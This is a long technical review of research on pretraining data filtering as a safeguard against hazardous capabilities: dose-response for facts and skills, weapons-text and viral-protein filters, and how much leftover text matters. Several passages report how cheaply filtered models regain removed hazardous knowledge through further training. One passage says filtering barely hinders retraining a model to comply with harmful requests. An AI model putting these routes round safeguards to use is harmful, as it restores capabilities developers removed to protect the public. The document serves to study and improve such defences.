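A hazardous capability also includes traits that look more like general tendencies, such as how readily a model complies with a dangerous request or how cautious its advice is. These depend on a lot of competing text, so the share is likely to matter more for them. But a filter on pretraining data mainly targets knowledge, and for knowledge the evidence leans towards the count.

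This evidence is only suggestive, because the argument rests on an analogy. None of these experiments varied the count and the share of technical knowledge separately in a large model. The planted documents also all taught one association, whereas real hazardous documents teach many. If 1,000 leftover documents each contain ten facts, drawn evenly from a pool of 1,000, each fact appears only ten times. Comparing the 1,000 documents directly with the threshold of 250 would then greatly exaggerate the danger. The comparison is more reasonable if the documents all explain the same crucial step.

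The developer whose corpus grew tenfold would be safer assuming that the count matters. To keep the number of target documents that get past the filter at 1,000, it would then have to raise the filter's recall from 99% to 99.9%. This would discard some harmless text unnecessarily if the share is what matters, but relying on the share when the count matters would expose the model to ten times as many target documents as intended.

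## Skills learned from small amounts of data

A skill has to work on new cases, so researchers can't measure exposure to it by counting copies of an answer. The oldest evidence on how little text a model needs to learn a skill comes from translation. Several models learned to translate from text that their developers had tried to remove or didn't know was there. More recently, researchers have planted simple procedures in training data, as others did with facts. In both cases a model can learn a skill from very few demonstrations, probably because it learns many of the parts from other text.

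### Languages learned by accident

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model released in 2019, on 40 gigabytes of web text after removing non-English pages. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues ran a language detector on the remaining text and found 10 megabytes of French, about 0.025% of the total. Their examples are mostly French phrases that an English page quotes and then translates.

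"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" tested GPT-2 on translation with a few sample translations in the prompt. It scored the output with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French into English but only 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. The best system at the time that had learned without any translations scored 33.5 from French into English, but such systems typically trained on about 500 times as much French. A few million tokens of French were therefore enough for a crude skill, and GPT-2 did better when it could rely on its strong English.

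Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, found that foreign text made up less than 1% of several supposedly English corpora. This still came to an estimated 222 million tokens (0.78%) in the corpus of the model RoBERTa and 406 million (0.22%) in that of T5. They then tested how well the models could label words by part of speech in about 50 languages. For the two sizes of RoBERTa, the rank correlation between accuracy in a language and the amount of text in that language was 0.59 and 0.67.

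RoBERTa did better than T5 on average, despite having about half as many foreign tokens in its corpus. This might suggest that the share of foreign text matters more than the amount, but T5 also couldn't represent many characters outside the Latin alphabet. The test also has a high baseline, since giving each French word its most common label scores 90%, compared with 94% for the smaller RoBERTa. The correlations don't prove that the foreign text caused the ability, because Blevins and Zettlemoyer did not retrain the models without it. They doubted that anyone could remove it all.

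For *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched the training corpus of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, for text that combined English with any of 44 other languages. About 1.4% of the documents or fragments they examined were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one sentence with its translation, for a total of more than 30 million translated pairs. They then trained smaller models on about 105 billion tokens each, removing one kind of text after another and replacing it with text from the rest of the corpus. The table shows average BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, without examples in the prompt.

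| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Examples containing translations made up only 0.5% of the training data, but removing them lowered the smaller model's score by more than half and the larger model's by less than a tenth. Removing all the foreign text that the software could detect left the larger model with 72% of its score and the smaller one with 9%. Briakou and colleagues suggest that the larger model made better use of the foreign text the software missed and of similarities between languages that share a script. A developer who tested this filter only on the smaller model would have thought that it worked.

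Labelling the output in the prompt with the language's own name for itself, such as "Français" instead of "French", improved the full PaLM model's translations out of English by an average of 14 points on a 100-point scale. The improvement vanished when the prompt included five examples. A poor score can therefore mean that the tester used the wrong prompt.

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on English and one other language, with and without the roughly 2% of documents that mixed the two. Removing those documents lowered the average translation score (BLEU) from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the documents with translations, about 0.3% of the corpus, raised it to 20.2. Restoring the documents that switched between languages without translating raised it to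 only 12.4, although there were five times as many of them.

Without mixed documents, the models still conveyed the gist of a sentence but lost details, for example translating a man's "kids" as his "family". Their scores on tests of understanding and reasoning changed by at most 4%. Translation seems to combine a general skill, which a model can learn from each language separately, with many facts about which words correspond, and removing the translations mostly took away the facts. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) supports this explanation, reporting that models more often translated a word correctly if the corpus happened to pair it with its translation.

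### A procedure planted in the training data

Gu and colleagues, who found a sharp threshold for invented biographies, ran a similar experiment on the procedure for calculating the slope of a line through two points. They took a collection of web pages about mathematics, replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples, and mixed the collection with ordinary web text. Each example used new coordinates between 0 and 99 and showed how to subtract them, divide one difference by the other and simplify the fraction.

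Accuracy on new problems stayed low until the collection reached a certain share of the mixture, then rose abruptly. With the share held fixed, accuracy rose just as abruptly with model size. In a run where the collection made up 40% of the mixture, the model solved 60% of the test problems. It had trained on fewer than 3.5 million of the 99 million possible problems, so it must have learned a method rather than memorised the answers.

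In a second task, the model had to find the largest of 30 numbers. The examples totaled 3 million tokens, less than 0.02% of the mathematics collection. When that collection made up half the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters reached 60% accuracy after training on fewer than 3,500 different examples. A model of the same size had learned almost none of the biographies after seeing each one about 3,000 times. The capacity theory can explain the difference, because learning one short procedure helps the model predict every example, whereas learning a biography helps it predict only that biography's text.

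The slope experiment doesn't show how many slope examples a model needs. Gu and colleagues varied the share of the whole mathematics collection, so a model that saw more slope examples also saw more subtraction and fractions. The threshold might depend on the worked slope examples, the other mathematics, or both.

### Why a skill has no exposure count

Gu and colleagues took the idea of testing slopes from Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, who wanted to know which documents a model relies on when it reasons. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million documents from the models' pretraining data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. Retraining the models without each document in turn would have been impossible, so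 they estimated its effect with an influence function:

$$I(x) = -\nabla_\theta f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(x)$$

Here *f* is the log-probability of the model's answer, *L*(*x*) is the loss on document *x*, *θ* is the vector of model parameters, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The term −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*x*) estimates how the parameters would shift if the document counted for slightly more in training. Multiplying by the gradient of *f* converts that shift into a change in the answer's log-probability.

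For 55% of factual questions, the smaller model's 500 most influential documents included one that stated the answer. For the larger model, the figure was 30%. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7% and zero, even though answers to some of the intermediate steps appeared elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents showed how to do the calculation, and a document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others that used different numbers. Pages that gave the method for finding a slope, as a formula or as code, ranked among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope problems in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger.

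A researcher counting a model's exposures to calculating slopes would have to include a JavaScript function, an exam question about angles and perhaps every page that subtracts one number from another. These documents don't all teach the same amount, and Ruis and colleagues found that individual documents usually had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual answers. A filter that searched for worked answers would miss most of the documents that teach the skill.

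Ruis and colleagues searched only 5 million documents, a small sample of the training data, so they may have missed the most influential ones. They think this is unlikely because the documents they found were clearly relevant and the same ones helped with many problems. They also tested only simple mathematics, and a model's ability to troubleshoot a failed experiment may depend on its training data in a different way.

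Later work suggests that text on other subjects can also help a model learn a skill. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on sequences generated by simple algorithms improves particular reasoning skills, which differ by algorithm. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), briefly training models on such data helped them learn afterwards from ordinary language, code and mathematics. The number of exposures a model needs to learn a hazardous skill may therefore depend on the rest of its training data, including text that no safety filter would target.

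### Many steps and sudden success

Even if a model learns every part of a skill gradually, its success at a long task can appear suddenly. If a task needs *k* steps, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of completing the task is

$$P = p^k$$

For a ten-step task, raising *p* from 0.7 to 0.95 increases the chance of success from 3% to 60%. The table shows how this chance depends on the number of exposures, assuming that accuracy on each step rises by 12.5 percentage points for every tenfold increase in exposures. That rate is about what researchers have found for facts in natural text, but the starting point is invented.

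| Exposures per step | Chance of getting one step right | Average number right out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57.5% | 5.8 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 70% | 7.0 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 82.5% | 8.3 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

The model improves steadily from the start, as the middle columns show. The last column alone could suggest that it learns almost nothing until it has had more than 100 exposures to each step.

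Researchers have argued since at least 2022 about a similar pattern, in which some abilities seem to be absent from small language models and to emerge abruptly in larger ones. Sceptics say that much of this is an artefact of the metric, because a test that credits only perfect answers hides gradual improvement that partial credit or the probability of the right answer would reveal. The slope experiment is open to this objection because Gu and colleagues graded only the final answer to a multi-step problem. But the metric can't explain every threshold, since the jump they found for biographies also appeared in the loss. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that the field still has no practical theory for predicting which abilities will emerge.

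For hazardous capabilities, it is useful to score both the full task and its individual steps. An attacker may need the whole procedure to work, so the chance of completing it matters in practice and is not just a quirk of scoring. But full-task scores give poor warning. If a model gets each of ten steps right 70% of the time, a tester who runs the full task 50 times has about a one-in-four chance of seeing no successes. Scoring the steps separately would immediately show how close the model is.

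The calculation also assumes that one mistake ruins the attempt. Suppose instead that the user can recognise a failed step and ask again, with up to three attempts at each step and an independent chance of success each time. The model with 70% accuracy per step would then complete the task 76% of the time instead of 3%. Retrying helps much less if the model lacks a necessary fact, because it will probably give the same wrong answer each time.

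### When a filter affects only some of the steps

A narrow filter, which removes only text about a specific hazard, won't lower accuracy on every step, because a model can learn many of the steps from ordinary biology. If *m* of the *k* steps depend on the filtered text, and the model gets each of the others right with probability *q*, then

$$P = q^{k-m}\,p^{m}$$

Suppose the unfiltered model has a 95% chance of getting each of the ten steps right, and the filter reduces this to 70% for each step it affects.

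| Steps the filter affects | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 10 | 3% |

If the filter affects only one step, success is proportional to accuracy on that step, and the apparent threshold disappears. Better general training can cancel the filter's benefit by raising *q*. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter lets through. They also note that filtering out whole scientific fields seems to give more durable protection than filtering out niche topics.

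A narrow filter can still work if it removes a fact that one step of the task requires, provided the model can't infer it and the user can't find it elsewhere. The probability *p* of completing that step is then close to zero, and so is the chance of completing the task. The developer therefore needs to know which steps a model can do when trained on no hazardous text. If it can do all of them, removing more of the hazardous text left after filtering won't prevent the capability.

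## Filtering out a hazardous domain

The most direct way to measure a filter's effect is to train two otherwise identical models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and give both the same tests. Each additional filter requires another pretraining run, so researchers have usually compared the full corpus with only one or two filters. In the language models they tested, filtering removed between a third and all of the model's advantage over random guessing on questions about the hazardous subject, with little loss on other tests. These experiments provide much less evidence about how performance on those questions depends on the amount of hazardous text that remains.

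### Language models without weapons text

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a richer mixture that was 23% academic papers. All the models trained on the same number of tokens. To build a keyword list, they had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on subjects close to biological weapons, and ended up with 6,178. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of those in the later mixture. Their weak filter treated the web text the same way, but in the later mixture it removed only the documents that a classifier also flagged, about 5% of the total.

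| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, options shown (868 questions) | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| WMDP-Bio, options hidden (1,076 questions) | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% | 25% |
| MMLU, a broad exam | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% | 25% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% | |

The strongly filtered model did no better than guessing when the options were hidden, but both filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing when the options were shown. On that second version, the two filtered models' scores differ by 1.4 points, less than the standard error of about 1.6, so we can't tell from it which filter worked better.

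The remaining margin might come from hazardous text that the filter missed, from ordinary biology, or from test-taking tricks. There is some evidence for the tricks. The strongly filtered model still scored 49% on 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The 868-question version leaves these questions out. O'Brien and colleagues also trained some filtered models on biology papers that they had rewritten to be false. This often raised the models' scores, although false papers shouldn't teach correct answers. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

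Filtering did not stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the abstracts were in the prompt. Filtering pretraining data therefore offers little protection when a model can search for the relevant text, although a user who can run that search could also read the results without the model.

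At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues tested a filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. The margin over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. If the uncertainties are standard errors, the true reduction in that margin could be from about 22% to 44%. Scores on general knowledge, science, code and prose did not drop significantly.

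In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the unfiltered model scored only about 12% after correcting for guessing, so filtering had less knowledge to remove than in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized and don't report how much of the corpus they removed, so their result can't be tied to a specific reduction in exposure.

Both groups filtered out knowledge, and filters may work less well against behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues also examined a 1.7-billion-parameter model that another team had trained on data without toxic and harmful text. This model was only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests than its unfiltered counterpart, and a prompt containing examples of compliance worked more often on the filtered model. They suggest that filtering protects against abilities that need precise facts, which appear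 in few documents, but not against a general readiness to comply. This fits the evidence on styles and behaviours, where a tendency with no trigger depended on much more of the corpus.

### How much the filters caught

To place these results on a dose-response curve, we need to know how much hazardous text remained after filtering. O'Brien and colleagues report a recall of 98% for their keyword list. Its precision was 58% on a test set of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and 44% when they added web pages. But they took those pages from documents the list had already flagged, so the pages couldn't be used to measure what it missed. The recall figure therefore applies to papers similar to those used to build the list, and the list's recall on ordinary web pages, which made up most of the corpus, is unknown.

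The flagged web pages allow a rough estimate of how much hazardous text the corpus originally contained. A language model classified about 11% of roughly 75,000 flagged pages as hazardous, meaning they covered the subjects that WMDP-Bio tests. If this share holds for everything the list flagged, about four million of the corpus's 410 million web documents (1%) were hazardous, and about eight in nine of the documents that the strong filter removed were harmless. If recall on web pages was also 98%, about 80,000 hazardous documents stayed in the corpus.

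A filter can also do well on test documents and badly on a real corpus. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had a language model write harmful ones by answering WMDP questions and harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. They scored their classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The best classifier scored 0.96 but took too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so they used a smaller one that scored 0.94. When they added the best classifier as a second step, the resulting filter slightly raised the model's score on hazardous questions. They suggest that real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones.

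### Viral proteins

Protein language models are much smaller than the largest chatbots, so it is affordable to train many filtered and unfiltered pairs. They learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, by predicting hidden ones. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. They compared unfiltered models with up to four filtered versions. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. Successively broader filters removed proteins from all viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), all viral proteins, and all viral proteins plus similar non-viral ones.

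They tested the models on three tasks:

- **Predicting hidden amino acids.** Filtering raised the loss on viral proteins at every model size, but changed the loss on other proteins by at most 0.008 nats.
- **Ranking mutations by their effect.** The score is the correlation between the model's ranking and laboratory measurements, with 1 for perfect agreement. Filtering lowered it significantly on viral proteins only in the two largest models, by 0.068 with 650 million parameters and 0.124 with 3 billion.
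- **Predicting which distant parts of a folded protein touch.** Precision on viral proteins fell by 1.6 percentage points with 150 million parameters and 2.8 points with 3 billion.

Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so part of the difference between sizes could be chance.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models because the unfiltered ones gained more from viral data as they grew. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with all viral proteins removed. The filtered models therefore also improved somewhat with size, despite never training on a viral protein.

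Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found a similar widening gap in language models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, after removing text on subjects such as cybersecurity and nuclear physics. They suggest that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning general language, which the filter leaves in, while larger models also learn the subject itself. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* also reports that filtering becomes more effective with scale. But the theories of model size imply that the gap can widen even while a given residual becomes more dangerous.

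The nested filters seem at first to give a dose-response curve. For the 650-million-parameter model, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest (4.8% of the corpus vs. 0.11%), but it raised the loss on viral proteins by only 1.6 times as much (0.161 nats vs. 0.102).

A single viral family, the Retroviridae, which includes HIV, accounts for most of the effect of filtering viral proteins out of the training data. In the largest model trained without any viral proteins, about 77.5% of the total rise in loss came from this family, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences. The unfiltered models also predicted this family best. The correlation on mutations fell by 0.342 for this family but only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. In general, the better the unfiltered model predicted a family, the more performance the filter removed.

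The narrowest filter already removed the human retroviruses. The broader filters mostly removed additional proteins that the models had learned less well, which explains why removing so many more made so little difference. Maiwald and colleagues also found that, at 650 million parameters, filtering mainly affected the families it removed, so training on one family was a poor substitute for training on another.

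Developers have released at least two biological models with similar exclusions. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, leaves out a large set of viral proteins. According to Maiwald and colleagues, its developers found that the exclusion substantially lowered performance on viral mutations and had little effect on performance on other mutations. Evo 2, a DNA model, trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of only 0.034 between Evo 2's predictions and laboratory results for mutations in human viruses. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody can say how much of this weakness comes from the exclusion.

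### Relearning as a measure of dose

Another way to measure dose is to train the filtered model further on text from the removed domain and count how many tokens it needs to catch up with the unfiltered model. A model that lacks the knowledge should need a lot of text, while one that has the knowledge but was trained not to show it should recover after very little.

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens from papers on the subjects that WMDP-Bio tests, in two passes. The models improved, but the researchers report that they remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered model. Matching it would therefore take more than 305 million tokens of this text. Maiwald and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the same experiment as having recovered the lost performance, at a cost of about $50 in compute.

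As a check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on Wikipedia articles instead. The filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores did not change, but a model trained on unfiltered data and then treated to suppress its hazardous knowledge quickly recovered that knowledge. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, and not that they still had it in suppressed form.

Maiwald and colleagues found that even the largest filtered protein model needed less than 1.4 billion tokens of the removed proteins to match the unfiltered model at predicting hidden amino acids in viral proteins. That took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 GPU and cost $47 to $79. The two smallest models recovered for a tiny fraction of that cost. The estimate excludes the cost of finding the data, but most of the relevant sequences are public. For weapons text, O'Brien and colleagues think the data would be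 harder to get than the compute, and note that creating WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000.

The results for Evo 2 depend on how closely related the viruses are. Wei, Che and colleagues trained it on most species in a viral genus and tested it on the one they had left out. After less than one hour of H100 time, its perplexity on that species was as low as on the harmless sequences in its original training data. When they left out a whole genus and trained for much longer, perplexity fell by about 20% in one case and barely changed in the other. So a sequence from a close relative can count as an exposure to the missing species. After about 29 hours of training on a wide range of viruses, the correlation on mutations rose from 0.034 to 0.164.

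The number of tokens needed for relearning also depends on the test. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data of models with 113 million to 1 billion parameters. It measured how much text from PubMed, a database of medical research, each filtered model needed to reach the unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed text.

| Study | Model | Test | Further training | Caught up? |
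|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | Language model, 1 billion parameters | Loss on PubMed text | 0.1 million tokens | Yes |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language model, 6.9 billion parameters | Accuracy on WMDP-Bio | 305 million tokens | No |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein model, 3 billion parameters | Loss on viral proteins | Under 1.4 billion tokens | Yes |

Glarou and Jaggi filtered out 20% of the tokens, or about 4 billion for the largest model. Training on a further 100,000 tokens can't have restored most of the medical knowledge in that text. The model probably learned the style of research papers, as the one-billion-parameter model that Banaei and colleagues studied seems to have done. A low loss on medical papers is therefore weak evidence that a model has relearned medicine.

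Glarou and Jaggi also trained models on the same filtered corpus with occasional updates that worsened their predictions on some of the removed documents. The largest of these models needed 2.1 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as the model with filtering alone. The filter left the same text for both models, so the amount of relearning can't depend only on the residual. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) similarly argues that missing information need not be the only reason the filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues relearn slowly.

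### Why relearning does not set a safe residual

A token of hazardous text can have a different effect at the end of training than it does when scattered through pretraining. So if a filtered model needs 300 million tokens of hazardous text, all at the end of training, to catch up with an unfiltered one, a developer can't conclude that 300 million tokens scattered through pretraining would be just as dangerous, or that leaving fewer in the pretraining data would be safe.

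Text concentrated at the end of training has some advantages over text scattered through pretraining. Little other text competes with it, the model has less time to forget each fact before seeing it again, and the model already knows the language and general science that the text assumes. The unfiltered protein models saw about 15 billion tokens of viral and similar proteins during pretraining, assuming the removed proteins were of average length. The filtered models caught up after training on less than a tenth of that. If hazardous text worked the same way, the scattered text that a filter missed would have to exceed the amount used for relearning to have the same effect.

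Other differences could make the scattered text more effective. O'Brien and colleagues used papers that were all in one format, and trained the models on each paper twice. A residual of the same size might contain the same facts in lectures, forum posts and news articles, and varied wording makes facts easier for a model to use. Their further training also changed the parameters in much smaller steps than most of pretraining did. Results from Harwani and Zheng suggest that a finished model may also learn more slowly than an unfinished one. Nobody has measured how these effects combine for hazardous text.

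Catching up completely also requires a much larger gain in capability than becoming slightly more dangerous does. The models that O'Brien and colleagues retrained had improved after 305 million tokens but hadn't caught up. A developer who wants to prevent even a small increase in capability needs to know the dose at which the score begins to rise. Relearning is more useful for comparing filters on otherwise identical models than for setting a limit on the residual.

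### Narrow or broad filters

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, has explained publicly why the company decided against filtering as an approach to chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about such weapons had relatively small effects on models' abilities in those areas. Broader filtering had mixed results, and Wei thought that making it work would probably require removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful for science. He also expected models to rely increasingly on their own research, which would make missing knowledge less of an obstacle. Anthropic instead relies on classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers.

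Kyle O'Brien, speaking for himself, replied that Jerry Wei's account left out most of what a reader would need to judge it. Wei didn't say how sophisticated the filter was, how much harmless knowledge the models lost, or whether the tests resembled textbook questions or practical tasks. He also didn't make clear whether Anthropic had run these experiments directly or extrapolated from simpler ones. In O'Brien's experience, replacing the removed documents with ones about harmless biology prevents most of the loss of harmless knowledge.

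The published experiments don't settle the disagreement. The filter Chen and colleagues chose cut the model's margin over random guessing by only a third. That fits Jerry Wei's description of narrow filtering, although they don't say how narrow the filter was. O'Brien and colleagues got a larger effect, but most of the documents their strong filter removed were probably harmless. They also used school and college exams to measure how much science the model had lost, and those exams can't show whether it lost something a working virologist needs.

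The protein experiments give narrow filtering more support. Removing 0.11% of the corpus had more than 60% of the effect of the broadest filter. But a model's ability to predict proteins from a viral family depends heavily on training on that family, whereas its ability to give practical help in a laboratory also depends on skills that a narrow filter doesn't remove.

A developer might avoid part of the trade-off by offering two models. O'Brien suggests giving the public a filtered model and giving registered scientists a second version trained on the removed text. Roland and colleagues designed a method that produces both from a single training run by storing each sensitive subject in a separate part of the network, which the developer can switch off.

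Developers' reports are little help in judging how well filtering works in practice. O'Brien and colleagues found that several companies mentioned filtering harmful text from pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they measured success. The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and unnecessary personal data, without giving amounts or any measured effect on the model. It leaves filters tailored to individual harms for the future.

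### What two doses reveal about a curve

Comparing a model trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data can show that the removed text mattered, but not how capability changes with exposure between those two points or what would happen with a better filter.

The results from O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the problem. With the answer options shown, the unfiltered model scored 18.0 points above guessing and the strongly filtered one 10.4 points above. Suppose that the filter left 2% of the hazardous text, as its measured recall suggests. Let *d* be the share of the hazardous text that remains, and let the margin over guessing be

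$$M(d) = b + (18.0 - b)\,d^{a}$$

Here *b* is the margin the model would have with no hazardous text, and *a* sets the shape of the curve. If *a* is 1, the curve is a straight line. If *a* is close to zero, even a tiny residual has a large effect. The filtered model's result provides one equation for two unknowns, so many curves fit it exactly. The table shows four possibilities, including a threshold somewhere above 2%.

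| Curve | Margin with no hazardous text | Margin with 2% left | Margin with 0.2% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.14 | 0 | 10.4 | 7.5 |
| *a* = 0.23 | 5.0 | 10.4 | 8.2 |
| Straight line (*a* = 1) | 10.2 | 10.4 | 10.2 |
| Threshold above 2% | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

If the first curve is right, the hazardous text left after filtering accounts for the filtered model's entire margin, and a filter that left a tenth as much would lower the score by almost three points. If the last curve is right, that stricter filter would not lower the score at all.

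On the version with hidden options, the strongly filtered model scored about the same as guessing. Allowing for sampling error, its true margin over guessing is unlikely to exceed two points, compared with 11.3 points for the unfiltered model. If 2% of the text remained and *b* is zero, *a* must be at least about 0.44. This rules out the flattest curves, but the result still fits either a straight line or a threshold. The two versions may also measure different things, since test-taking tricks probably help more when the model can see the options. All of these calculations would change if the filter missed more web pages than its recall on papers suggests.

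A third dose would help, and O'Brien and colleagues have already released a model that could supply it. They trained it with a much less aggressive filter, which removed only 0.9% of the web documents and 2% of those in the later mixture, but their paper doesn't report its scores. Anyone could test this model, although placing it on the curve would also require an estimate of how much hazardous text the filter missed.

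Maiwald and colleagues trained up to five versions of each model, but each broader filter removed additional kinds of protein instead of more of the same kind. Their results therefore show which proteins matter, but not how many sequences from a given family a model needs. To measure that, an experimenter would have to filter one kind of text and let a different, known share of it through in each training run.

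## Letting a known fraction slip through the filter

Since 2025, a few groups have run experiments that let a known share of the target text past the filter, always with harmless subjects such as medicine or Spanish. In their loss measurements, the first small share to get through usually undid the most of the filter's effect, and each further share undid less.

### Measuring a filter by lost compute

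In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered medicine out of educational web pages and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They wanted the models to stay good at neighbouring subjects such as biology. They tried a document filter, which deletes whole pages, and a token filter, which judges each token separately. The stricter version of the token filter, called removal, replaces every medical token with a placeholder, and the model never trains to predict what was there.

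A difference in loss is hard to interpret, so Rathi and Radford converted it into compute. Suppose a filtered model trained with compute $C_f$ reaches some loss on medical papers, and an unfiltered model needs only $C_b$ to reach the same loss. The compute slowdown is

$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b}$$

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. An unfiltered model could therefore match one trained with token removal at predicting medical papers using less than a seven-thousandth of the compute.

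The 30-fold and 7,000-fold slowdowns correspond to much smaller differences in loss, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to compute to the power of −0.05 (an invented but plausible exponent), a 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss 19% higher, and a 7,000-fold slowdown a loss 56% higher. The 7,000-fold figure also seems to be extrapolated. If the training text grew in proportion to the parameters, the smallest model in the series used roughly 1/900 of the compute of the largest, so no unfiltered model was small enough to match the token-filtered one.

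Loss also overstates how much token filters remove, because a model that has never trained to predict medical words will give them low probabilities even if it has picked up some of their meaning from context. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this problem for the milder token filter, which lets the model read medical tokens without training to predict them, so they also tested the 1.8-billion-parameter models on questions. All the filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. When the models answered health questions in their own words, token filtering cut the rate of correct answers at least tenfold, and document filtering reduced it less. Token filtering seems to remove more knowledge than document filtering, but the difference is probably far smaller than the ratio of 7,000 to 30.

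Much of the difference probably comes from the medical text that the document filter left in. The token classifier found at least one medical token on 77% of the pages. The document filter flagged 18% of pages, so at least 59% of the original pages stayed in the corpus with some medical text, often just a phrase or two. The document classifier had an F1 score of 0.94, which shows that a filter can score well on a test of whole documents and still leave a lot of the subject in the corpus.

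### Raising the error rate on purpose

To find out how much labelling mistakes matter, Rathi and Radford took the labels from their best token classifier and flipped each one with probability *r*, so that some medical tokens became "harmless" and some harmless tokens became "medical". The classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping a wrong label corrects it, so the new error rate is

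$$e = 0.11 + 0.78\,r$$

If *r* is 5%, one in 20 of the medical tokens that the filter would have caught gets through, and the error rate rises to about 15%. The researchers trained a series of models with up to 521 million parameters at each error rate.

The slowdown fell as a power law in the error rate, so a small increase from a low level made the filter much less effective, while an increase from a high level made little difference. Suppose, for example, that the slowdown were proportional to 1/*e*², where *e* is the error rate. Raising *e* from 11% to 22% would remove 75% of the slowdown, and raising it from 22% to 33% would remove only another 14% of the original amount. A developer with an accurate filter would therefore lose much more from a small lapse than one with a poor filter.

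The curve only approximates a dose-response curve for the text that slips through a filter. It starts at an error rate of 11%, so it can't show what happens as a filter approaches perfection, although some of those errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. The flips also removed harmless text and scattered the surviving medical tokens at random. Real filters tend to miss whole passages, which are probably more informative than the same number of isolated words.

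In another experiment, Rathi and Radford switched the filter on late, which let a known share of the data through in one block. Waiting until 40% of training had passed made the filter about a tenth as effective. This is surprising because Wei and colleagues found that their one-billion-parameter models had forgotten texts planted only in the first quarter of training. General familiarity with a subject may last longer than memory of particular passages.

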